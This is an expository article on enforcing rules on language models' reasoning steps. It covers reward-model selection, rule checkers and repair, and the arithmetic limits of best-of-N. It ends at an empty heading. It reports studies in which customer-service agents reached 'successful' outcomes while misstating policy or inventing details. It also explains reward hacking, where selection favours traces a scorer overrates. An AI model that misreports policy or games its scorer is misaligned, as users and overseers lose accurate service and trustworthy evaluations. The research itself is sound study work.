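# Enforcing constraints on the reasoning steps of language models: selecting among sampled traces and repairing violations

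## What does it mean to constrain a reasoning step?

Large language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps form a *reasoning trace*, which a person or program can inspect along with the answer. Inspection regularly finds traces that break a rule but still reach an acceptable answer. Two families of methods try to prevent this while the model is in use, without retraining it. One samples several traces and keeps the one that a trained model rates highest. The other tests the steps against explicit rules and repairs those that fail. Both assume some definition of what it means for a step to break a rule.

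Family relations make a convenient example because the rules are few and familiar. Suppose a model is told that Ann is Bea's mother, Bea is Carl's full sister, and Carl is Dora's father, and is asked how Ann is related to Dora. The model answers three times, and each trace starts by restating these facts.

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Ann is Carl's mother | Ann is Carl's aunt | Ann is Carl's aunt |
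| Answer | grandmother | great-aunt | grandmother |
| Do all steps keep the kinship rules? | yes | no | no |
| Is the answer correct? | yes | no | yes |

The false step is an easy mistake to make because the puzzle does contain an aunt (Bea is Dora's aunt). The rest of trace B follows correctly from the false step, since the aunt of one's father is one's great-aunt, but the answer is wrong. Trace C reaches the right answer, either because its later steps don't use the false step or because a second mistake cancels the first.

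### Rules as functions of a partial trace

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, describe a system that corrects a model's reasoning while the model is still writing, and they define the objects involved with some care. A trace is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model emits one by one. A *step* is a contiguous stretch of the trace: a line of argument, a call to an external tool, a remark on earlier work. The trace up to and including step $k$ is a *prefix*, written $\tau_{\le k}$, and whatever comes after it is the *suffix*. A *rule*, or constraint, is a function $\pi$ that takes a prefix and returns one of three values:

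$$\pi(\tau_{\le k}) \in \{\text{satisfied},\ \text{violated},\ \text{unknown}\}$$

A rule returns "unknown" when the prefix does not yet contain enough information to decide. A policy is a set of rules, and a trace complies with it when no rule returns "violated" on any prefix.

The function takes a prefix because a single step is usually not enough to show whether a rule has been broken. Whether "Ann is Carl's aunt" breaks a rule, for example, depends on the facts before it. Under a literal reading of the definition of compliance, one prefix that violates a rule makes the whole trace non-compliant, even if the model writes "but wait" two lines later and corrects itself. A rule that is still unknown at the end does not count against compliance, but it does lower the compliance *score* that Bhat and colleagues also define, which is the fraction of rules satisfied.

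Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that monitors programs as they run, already used a similar set of three values. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse a logic called LTL₃, in which a statement about a sequence of states is true of a prefix if every possible continuation satisfies it, false if no continuation does, and "?" otherwise. A verdict of true or false is final. For example, the requirement that a system never enter a bad state can become false at any moment, but it cannot become true while the system keeps running.

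The definition of Bhat and colleagues does not require verdicts to be final. Suppose a model is instructed to end its reasoning with a fixed disclaimer. A prefix that ends in the disclaimer seems to satisfy the instruction, and one more word violates it, whereas under LTL₃ the verdict stays open until the trace ends. If verdicts can change, a system that interrupts a model at the first "violated" may be interrupting over something the model would have corrected on its own.

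Judging rules one at a time also loses information. In an example that Amjad and colleagues discuss, "eventually *a*, or eventually not *a*" is true before anything has happened, while each half alone is still "?". The opposite case arises easily in instructions to a model. A five-word limit and a required six-word disclaimer are each "?" at the start, although no trace can satisfy both.

### Three kinds of constraint

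In the puzzle, an inference must follow from its premises, which is a logical constraint. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, study kinship puzzles of this type. They separate *stated* steps, which repeat the problem, from *inferred* steps. They call an inferred step sound when its conclusion follows from the premises it cites by a rule in a fixed set.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The premises of "Ann is Carl's mother" are the facts about Ann and Bea and about Bea and Carl; facts about Dora are not included. With this definition, the paper distinguishes a *native error*, a step that is wrong in itself, from an *accumulation error*, a valid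 step with a false premise. In Trace B, "aunt" is a native error and "great-aunt" is an accumulation error.

Not every framework defines a verdict for that later step. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier that judges the last step of each prefix, assuming everything before it is correct. The verifier reports the first step that fails, and after that point it may output anything.

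Other constraints come from the task and can't be derived from logic. Many apply to *agents*, models that act through tools such as a customer database. Bhat and colleagues give an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service: when an agent cancels an order, it must return the credit to the original source of payment. An agent that refunds a gift card instead could make no logical error and still break the rule. Some policies also specify a sequence of steps, such as the checks an agent must make before it changes a customer's mobile data plan.

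The remaining kind of constraint governs the form of the reasoning: its language, length, layout or sequence. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) paired 300 questions with instructions of this kind, such as to reason only in Chinese, use no commas, or write the reasoning as JSON, a structured data format. They tested six open models, applying the instructions once to the reasoning trace and once to the final response. Average compliance was 15.6% in the traces and 57.3% in the responses. No model ever followed the JSON or all-capitals instruction in its trace, but DeepSeek-R1 followed the language instruction every time.

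Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at the 20th percentile of each model's unconstrained length, so a model that ignored the instruction would still comply about a fifth of the time. The results date from October 2025 and leave out closed models, whose interfaces did not expose their traces.

### Compliance and accuracy

Compliance depends on the steps and accuracy on the answer, so four combinations are possible. Traces A, B and C show three of them. The fourth is a compliant trace with a wrong answer, which can occur if the model misreads the puzzle and takes Carl for Dora's full brother. Every inference can then be valid, but the answer will be "mother", which is wrong.

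Chen and Ma have such misreadings in mind when they call soundness "necessary but not sufficient" for a correct answer. They are right that it is not sufficient, but trace C shows that it is not necessary either. Their own main measure would give trace C full marks, because it compares only the final relation with the correct one.

Trace C has many real counterparts in mathematics. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 flaws in the reasoning behind a small model's correct answers into six types. In the largest group, with 34 instances, the model applied an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 15 were errors that did not affect the answer, and 21 were "miracle steps", in which the right expression appears without a derivation.

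Mang and colleagues then tested stronger models on 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had relied on flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the team chose the questions for this weakness, the figures show that the problem persisted in the strong models of 2025, but not how common it is.

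The gap can be wider with task rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined the successes of three models on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained a violation, such as a misstated policy or an invented detail. By the benchmark's own count, the models succeeded in all four attempts on between 18% and 58% of tasks. When attempts with violations were counted as failures, the range fell to between 2% and 24%.

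Two features of the study probably affect these numbers. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested. The test also disqualified attempts for poor service, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, which is not a policy breach in the ordinary sense.

Compliance and accuracy can still be correlated. Kwon and colleagues found that each model followed instructions about its reasoning more often on the question sets where its answers were more accurate. With only five question sets per model, the most likely explanation is that hard questions lower both.

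### What a scorer and a checker do with the three traces

A *learned scorer* is a trained model that estimates the quality of a step or a whole trace as a number. An *outcome reward model* scores the whole solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step, and developers train the two differently. In *best-of-N* selection, a system samples *N* complete traces and keeps the one with the highest score.

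An outcome reward model that had learned to predict whether answers are correct would probably rank B last among the kinship traces and have little basis for ranking A above C. A process reward model should give C a lower score for "aunt", but this isn't guaranteed. Best-of-N only compares the sampled traces with each other, so if the model had produced only B and C, it would have returned one of them.

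A *checker* applies an explicit rule to a step and returns pass, fail or unknown. A checker with a kinship table would find that a full sister's mother is "mother", so it would fail the "aunt" step in both B and C, regardless of their final answers. In *detect-and-repair*, the system then corrects the step, here to "mother", and either continues or has the model regenerate the steps after it. Once repaired, both traces would most likely end in "grandmother".

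An extractor must first turn the sentence into the values that the table takes (mother, full sister, aunt). This step, called *state extraction*, can introduce its own errors. If the extractor reverses the direction of a relation, the verdict is useless even when the table is correct.

A checker can make a *false acceptance*, passing a step that breaks a rule, or a *false alarm*, flagging a step that follows the rule. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify to Amplify* that false acceptances are usually more harmful, because the model builds on the error, whereas after a false alarm the system can ask for another step. They also show that the two trade off against each other and that, for certain classes of checker, tolerating one more false acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of false alarms.

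A *sound checker* never accepts a step that breaks the rule it encodes. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every step is sound. It also applies only to the rules that somebody encoded. *Coverage* is the share of the intended rules that some checker encodes, and it can be low even when every checker is sound. For example, the mother of an aunt may be a grandmother or, if the aunt married into the family, no blood relation, so a careful table of kinship rules has no entry for that pair. Chen and Ma leave steps outside their table unchanged, whether they are right or wrong.

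Sometimes the written policy doesn't fully capture the intended one. Bhat and colleagues found that the written policy allowed a data top-up of up to 2GB where the benchmark required exactly 2GB, so a checker that followed it would have accepted a 1GB top-up.

If a system finds no compliant trace, it can return no answer, which is called *abstention*. Plain best-of-N cannot abstain, because some trace always has the highest score.

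### Soundness and completeness in different papers

Papers on this subject use "sound" and "complete" in several senses, occasionally within the same paper.

| Source | "Sound" | "Complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | every provable sentence is true | every true sentence is provable |
| Balcan and colleagues (2025) | the verifier accepts only traces in a reference set | it accepts all of that set, or a large share |
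| Balcan and colleagues (2026) | the verifier accepts no incorrect step | it flags no correct step |
| Chen and Ma | a step follows from its cited premises | (not in use) |
| Bhat and colleagues, on writing checkers | a checker's output matches its rule on all inputs | every rule has a checker |
| Bhat and colleagues, on the system at work | it returns only solutions that pass the checkers | the checkers catch every violating trace |

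Balcan and colleagues (2025) caution readers against confusing their terms with those of logic. The caution matters because soundness in their sense depends on the reference set. Someone could solve the puzzle by first noting that Bea is Dora's aunt on her father's side and that Ann is Bea's mother. This reasoning is valid, but if the reference set held only trace A, a sound verifier in their sense would have to reject it.

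"False positive" is also ambiguous. Mang and colleagues use it for a correct answer with flawed reasoning. This includes trace C, because one of their six types covers errors that don't affect the answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the term in the same general sense, but its annotators could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer, so trace C might not count. In work on checkers, such as that of Bhat and colleagues, a "positive" is more often a flagged violation, so a false positive is a false alarm, which is nearly the opposite mistake.

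## How does a learned scorer choose among sampled traces?

To select among traces by score, a system first samples *N* traces for the same problem from a language model, the *generator*, with enough randomness that they differ. It divides each trace into steps and runs a learned scorer over them. If the scorer gives one number per step, the system combines these into a single score for the trace. It then returns the trace with the highest score, or takes a vote on the answer, weighting each trace by its score. The method does not require the correct answer, so it also applies to unsolved problems.

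Researchers divide traces into steps in very different ways. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its generator to write one step per line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) split traces at blank lines, and *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used segments of up to 2,048 tokens. A low step score may therefore apply to a single equation or to several pages of argument.

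### Combining the step scores

Suppose a model answers the kinship puzzle three more times, each time in four steps, and a process reward model gives the steps the following invented scores.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Product | Last | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.41 | 0.80 | grandmother |
| Trace E | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 | **0.55** | 0.97 | great-aunt |
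| Trace F | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.99** | grandmother |

Each rule selects a different trace. The minimum depends only on the weakest step, so it selects D. Four steps at 0.80 lower the product more than one at 0.60, so the product selects E, which has the wrong answer. The last-score rule uses only the final step's score, so it selects F. A vote weighted by the products would select "grandmother", with 0.81 against 0.55 for "great-aunt", even though E has the highest product of the three.

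The product also gives longer traces lower scores. Ten steps that each score 0.95 multiply to 0.60, and twenty multiply to 0.36, although no single step is worse. This may not matter much in practice. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems out of 500, and weighted voting brought no noticeable improvement.

What the product means depends on what the step scores mean. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, write $h(t)$ for the probability that the reasoning first goes wrong at step $t$, given that it had not gone wrong before. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a trace of $T$ steps never goes wrong is

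$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

They train a scorer to estimate $h(t)$ and criticise most earlier process reward models for treating each step in isolation. This criticism does not quite fit the scorer of Lightman and colleagues, which takes the whole prefix as input. Its training labels stop at the first error, so every labelled step follows only correct steps, and its scores are in effect estimates of $1 - h(t)$.

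Other scorers estimate the chance that the trace will end in a correct answer. Multiplying these scores counts the same doubt repeatedly. If the chance of success stays at 0.5 through four steps, the product is 0.06, so the last score is the natural one to use. A single scorer can also mix the two meanings. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that in existing process reward models, a large share of the lowest step scores fell on the step that states the final answer, so selecting by the minimum comes close to judging the answer alone.

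### Outcome and process reward models

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model takes a problem $q$ and a complete solution $x$ and estimates the probability $p = \text{ORM}(q, x)$ that the final answer is correct. A process reward model instead estimates $p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, the probability that step $x_t$ is correct given the problem and the steps before it.

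Developers usually start from a language model and train it as a classifier. For a process reward model with step labels $y_t \in \{0,1\}$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \bigl[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\bigr]$$

An outcome reward model uses the same loss with one label for the whole solution. A program can assign that label automatically by comparing the final answer with a known one. But trace C gets the same label as trace A, even though C contains a false step. The label also doesn't show where a wrong solution made its error, so the scorer has to infer this from many examples.

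Step labels locate errors, but they can be defined in more than one way. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), separates labels for *correctness*, whether a step is right in itself, from labels for *value*, how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A step can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, a step that restates the problem is correct but may add nothing, while "Ann is Carl's aunt" is false but harmless if the model later ignores it.

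Most scorers return only numbers, but a *generative* scorer first writes a critique and then derives its score from that text. Liu and colleagues report that this often works better with the same underlying model but takes longer. They also find that process reward models tend to be better at selecting traces on multi-step problems, provided the step labels are reliable.

### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

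Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had human annotators label the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative step. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as valid steps that made no progress. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

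Many wrong solutions contain obvious errors, and labelling them teaches a scorer little. The team therefore chose convincing wrong solutions, which the current process reward model scored highly despite their wrong final answers, and retrained it as labels came in. In a smaller simulation, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

For the main test, the team sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The process reward model's top choice was correct on 78.2% of the problems, and its lead over the outcome reward model and majority voting grew with *N*. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 samples each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome model's small lead over voting came entirely from the AMC mathematics competitions. It did worse than voting on the calculus, chemistry and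 physics exams.

The large-scale comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels, because the outcome model trained on ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the process model trained on solutions chosen to be difficult. The team therefore repeated it with small models, using the large process reward model in place of the annotators to label the same solutions in different ways. Step labels produced the best scorer at every dataset size. Labels that marked a solution correct only when every step passed worked better than labels based on the final answer alone, probably because final-answer labels reward traces like C.

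Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found no difference in final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to that study's smaller number of step labels, and their own results with little data are consistent with this explanation.

Later work has mostly kept this design but replaced the annotators. Newer models also recheck and correct earlier steps within a trace, and labels that stop at the first error leave out everything after it. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore uses a reasoning model to label every step, including those after a mistake.

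### Step labels without human annotators

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels each reasoning step by sampling. A model called the *completer* writes several continuations, or *rollouts*, from the prefix ending at that step, and a program checks their final answers. If $k$ of $K$ rollouts succeed, the *soft* label is $k/K$, while the *hard* label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. With eight rollouts per step, this method produced about 440,000 labelled solutions without human judgement of steps.

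Testing every prefix of a long trace takes a lot of compute. OmegaPRM, the method of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, uses binary search to find the first error. It tests the prefix that ends at the middle of the trace, then continues in the later half if some rollout succeeds, or in the earlier half if none does. A trace of 16 steps then needs about four tests. Xiong and colleagues point out that this relies on an approximate assumption that the chance of success only falls as the trace proceeds.

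A stronger language model can also judge the steps directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained scorers on labels from several sources and tested them in two ways. In best-of-8, each scorer chose among eight solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of annotated solutions, each scorer had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

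| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The scorer trained on human labels was by far the best at detecting errors, though it used the least data, and the judge's labels worked better than rollout labels on the same solutions. The four scorers differed little in best-of-8 accuracy, and plain majority voting, at 66.2%, beat them all. The team then kept only the solutions on which the judge and the rollouts agreed about where the error was, about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

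Developers can plant errors in traces instead of looking for them, so that they know where the first error is. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start from a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified. They corrupt one step and recompute all later steps as if the corrupted conclusion were true. For most kinds of error, the prover then confirms that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the steps before it. They then translate both chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background. In the kinship puzzle, this procedure would turn trace A into trace B by changing "mother" to "aunt" and, as a result, the final "grandmother" to "great-aunt".

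On seven logical benchmarks, the resulting scorers raised average best-of-8 accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for a Qwen model. The strongest alternative scorers reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the gain over them is small, at least for Qwen. The scorers transferred weakly to mathematics, where the Llama scorer's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2 with 20,000 examples. The errors also come from templates, which may not cover the mistakes models make on their own.

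Chi and Wang also tested general-purpose models on their data. The best, Gemini-3.1, classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of traces. They conclude that finding the first error is a separate difficulty, but step classification errors alone could produce this gap. To locate a first error at the third step, a model must classify all three steps correctly, which happens in $0.941^3$, or 83%, of cases if its mistakes are independent.

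*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a scorer for proofs written in ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

**A model's own probabilities.** Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor known answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. A candidate position $j$ for the first error gets the score

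$$\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where the first term drops out if $j$ stands for "no error". Take a trace of three steps for which the probabilities of a plus are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. An error at step 2 has probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, and no error at all has $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.16$, so step 2 is the best guess.

The method scores several traces together, because language models tend to judge more reliably when they can compare. However, the joint score could become very high when every trace was assigned the same error position, regardless of where the errors really were, so the method includes a correction for this. A scorer is then trained to find the positions that the joint score favours. It located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging traces one at a time. A likely weakness is that errors the underlying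 model rates as plausible will also be labelled as plausible.

### Why rollout labels are noisy

Some errors in rollout labels would remain even with unlimited sampling, because rollouts measure a step's value (the chance of reaching the right answer from it), while developers often want to know whether the step is correct. Suppose a completer recovers from an incorrect step one time in ten. With hard labels, which mark a step correct if any rollout succeeds, eight rollouts will mark that step correct with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. On a difficult problem, a completer might succeed from a correct step only one time in twenty, and eight rollouts would then mark that step incorrect with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$.

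The results of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues partly fit this pattern. The scorer trained on their own rollouts accepted 91% of correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 41% on olympiad problems, where the scorer trained on human labels accepted 87%. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite failure, accepting 94% of the correct olympiad solutions but finding the error in only 7% of the flawed ones.

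Small samples add noise of their own, which Xiong and colleagues measured in October 2026. They define the *recoverability* of a prefix $p$ as the probability that the generator $\pi$, left unchanged, reaches a correct answer from it:

$$V^{\pi}(q,p) = \Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid q, p)$$

An obvious way to label a step is by the change in value it makes, $\Delta_t = V^{\pi}(q,p_t) - V^{\pi}(q,p_{t-1})$. These changes were estimated for three open models on five sets of competition problems, using 16 rollouts from before each step and 16 from after it. Only some of the changes could be statistically resolved: 24.0% for Qwen3-14B, 18.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 2.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The figure for gpt-oss-20b is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% to 47.2%.

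These low shares follow from the arithmetic of sampling. When the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from 16 rollouts has a standard error of 0.125, and the difference between two such estimates has one of about 0.18. Only a change of roughly 0.35 would stand out at the usual 5% level. To detect a change of size $\delta$ with 80% probability near a success rate $\mu$, one needs about

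$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}$$

rollouts at each end. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $\mu = 0.5$ this comes to about 1,600.

The value of 0.05 is the average change along one trace by Qwen3-14B, and a success rate of one half is the worst case. Across the five benchmarks, the same model's average absolute change was 0.215, which requires about 85 rollouts by the same formula. Many steps therefore need fewer rollouts to label than the estimate based on 0.05 suggests, but 85 is still ten times as many as Math-Shepherd used.

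Small losses can add up to a measurable one. Along that trace, estimated recoverability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, although no single change could be distinguished from noise. Xiong and colleagues therefore compare each prefix with the bare problem and look for the first point where recoverability has dropped by 30%, in this case below about 0.62. The estimate must be past this line by one standard error, which is a lenient margin. They label the step that crosses the line "reject" and earlier steps that are above it by the same margin "accept". They discard steps too close to the line to call and everything after the crossing. The rejected step is where the damage became measurable, but an earlier step may have done more of it.

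### Using scores while the trace is being written

Best-of-N applies its scores once all the traces are complete, whereas *beam search* applies them during generation: the system samples several candidates for the next step, keeps the $b$ prefixes with the best scores, extends each of them, and repeats. In the kinship puzzle, four candidates might include "Ann is Carl's mother" twice and "Ann is Carl's aunt" twice. With $b = 2$ and a good scorer, the search drops both "aunt" prefixes before any later step builds on them. If the scorer is bad, the search keeps those prefixes instead and is unlikely to recover the correct relation. Some systems run several independent beams to preserve variety.

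A search may choose better prefixes to extend if it scores them by value rather than correctness. A correctness scorer gives a high score to a step that merely repeats the problem, so the search can fill up with such steps. Value is the chance of reaching a correct answer from a prefix, which rollouts estimate. Labels derived from rollouts may therefore be useful for search even if they are poor for locating errors.

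Beam search generates several candidates at every step, even when most of them are fine. Xiong and colleagues examined 27 candidates for the same next step and found a median recoverability of 0.938, with only two at 0.5 or below. Their method, Self-Step Rejection, therefore samples one candidate at a time and scores it with a small add-on to the generator, called a gate. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the step becomes part of the trace. Otherwise the system discards it and samples again from the same prefix.

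Two limits restrict how often the system resamples steps. After eight failed attempts at one position, it accepts the highest-scoring attempt, and after twelve rejections on one problem, it accepts every further step without a test. With Qwen3-14B, the gate rejected 21% of candidates. The system reached the eight-attempt limit on 0.4% of steps and the twelve-rejection limit on 3.0% of problems, so the traces included a few steps that the gate had rejected or never scored. Accuracy still rose on average for all three models, and the system used 1.21 to 1.40 times the tokens of a single trace.

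A scorer can separate good prefixes from bad ones across a whole dataset and still be of little use for choosing among candidates for a single step. Hard problems and late stages of a trace both correlate with low recoverability, so a scorer can do well across the dataset by tracking only these. But the candidates for one step share the same problem and prefix, so difficulty and stage can't distinguish them. Xiong and colleagues therefore added pairs of steps to the training data, one accepted and one rejected from the same prefix, and trained the gate to rank the accepted step higher.

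### What the score represents

All these scorers learn to predict labels, which come from an annotator's opinion, the success of some rollouts, a prover's verdict or a language model's own probabilities. The score estimates how likely a step is to be correct, or to lead to a correct answer, and does not come from applying a written rule. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction between a process reward model, which predicts a verdict, and a program that checks a declared condition. Chi and Wang's scorers learn from training data that depends on formal rules, but they also select traces without running the prover.

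Lightman and colleagues give an example of an error that a process reward model missed. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. One solution gave 1/6, based on five favourable outcomes out of thirty, one per colour. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The false step reads like a sound counting argument, and the scorer did not carry out the count.

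The same limitation applies to rules that the labels never covered. A scorer trained on mathematics won't have learned that refunds must go to the original source of payment, and teaching it this rule would normally take new labels. Some generative scorers accept written criteria as input, as Liu and colleagues describe, so a developer can add the refund rule without retraining. The score is still a prediction of whether the trace meets the criteria, and it can mislead if they omit an important requirement, even when the critique is fluent.

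## What does a high score guarantee?

How often a high-scoring trace breaks a rule depends on how many of the generator's traces comply and how well the scorer separates those from the rest. If the scorer only passes or rejects each trace, basic probability gives two limits on what selection can achieve.

### Two limits on selection

Suppose each trace for a problem complies with the rules with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ traces then break a rule with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one complies is

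$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Even a perfect scorer cannot beat this figure, because selection can only return traces that the generator has written. With $p = 0.2$ and $N = 8$, the chance is 83%. With $p = 0.02$, a system needs about 88 traces to reach the same chance.

The formula holds for a single problem, so applying it to an average of $p$ over many problems can mislead. If $p$ is 0.4 on half the problems and zero on the other half, the average is still 0.2, but eight samples include a compliant trace only 49% of the time, and no value of $N$ raises this above 50%.

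Now suppose the scorer passes a compliant trace with probability $r$ and a violating trace with probability $f$. A random trace is compliant and passes with probability $pr$, and violates a rule and passes with probability $(1-p)f$. The compliant share of accepted traces is therefore

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

which does not depend on $N$. With $p = 0.2$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the share is $0.18/0.26$, or 69%. At least one of eight traces passes 91% of the time. If the system returns the first trace that passes, and nothing if none does, the outcomes are as follows.

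| Traces sampled | Returns a compliant trace | Returns a violating trace | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 8 | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 64 | 69% | 31% | 0% |

With eight samples, at least one trace complies 83% of the time, but the system returns a compliant trace only 63% of the time. In about a tenth of cases, no trace complies and the scorer passes one anyway. Drawing more samples turns abstentions into answers, and 31% of those answers break a rule. A larger $N$ can therefore do harm when a violation is much worse than a missing answer.

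The formula is easier to use as odds: the odds that an accepted trace complies are $\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{f}$, in this case $\frac14 \times 9 = 2.25$. For 95% of accepted traces to comply, $f$ would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.012. On a harder problem with $p = 0.02$, only 16% of the traces accepted by the original scorer would comply, so a pass is weaker evidence of compliance when compliant traces are rarer. A sound checker has $f = 0$ for the rule it encodes, so every trace it accepts complies with that rule.

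These figures also depend on the scorer's mistakes being independent across traces. But a generator often repeats a mistake, and a scorer that misses it in one trace will probably miss it in the next.

### Why a larger *N* can make the best score worse

Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, but the highest score tends to rise with the number of traces, so increasing $N$ has much the same effect as raising a threshold. This helps as long as most top-scoring traces are compliant, but hurts if the very highest scores belong to traces that the scorer badly overrates.

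Suppose 20% of traces comply, 79% break a rule and get low scores, and 1% break a rule but score higher than everything else. Best-of-N returns a compliant trace if the sample includes at least one of the 20% and none of the 1%, which happens with probability $0.99^N - 0.79^N$.

| Traces sampled | 1 | 8 | 14 | 100 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner complies | 20% | 77% | 83% | 37% | 0.6% |

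The scorer is wrong about only one trace in a hundred, but a sample of 512 almost always includes such a trace, and it is always the one selected. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *over-optimisation*.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how bad the effect can get. They measure the scorer's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between the score and the true quality of ordinary samples from the generator. A second quantity, $C$, measures how rarely the generator produces outputs like those of an ideal system. If the ideal system returns only compliant traces, in the proportions in which the generator writes them, then $C = 1/p$. (The paper's name for $C$ is coverage, but it has nothing to do with the share of rules that checkers encode.) When quality lies between 0 and 1 and $N$ is large enough, best-of-N falls short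 of the ideal system by at most about

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

up to a constant factor. The first term shrinks as the sample becomes more likely to include a good trace. The second grows as the sample reaches further into the rare outputs on which the scorer may be wrong. If the scores in the invented example are close to 1 for compliant and overrated traces and close to 0 for the rest, $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.01. The second term then reaches 1 at $N = 100$, where the bound no longer rules out any outcome.

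For some problems, the loss does grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, best-of-N has a loss on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the best possible $N$, whereas the lowest achievable loss is on the order of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and constants ignored, these losses are 0.046 and 0.01.

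Best-of-N does much better when none of the good outputs is extremely rare compared with its share in the ideal system. The invented example meets this condition, under which the theory suggests an $N$ of around $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 12. The true optimum is 14, but the estimate is this close partly by luck, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant. The right $N$ is hard to choose in practice because it differs between problems and depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

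Not every scorer shows this decline within the range tested. The lead of Lightman and colleagues' process reward model over majority voting was still growing as $N$ rose to 1,860.

### Penalising scores that are too good to trust

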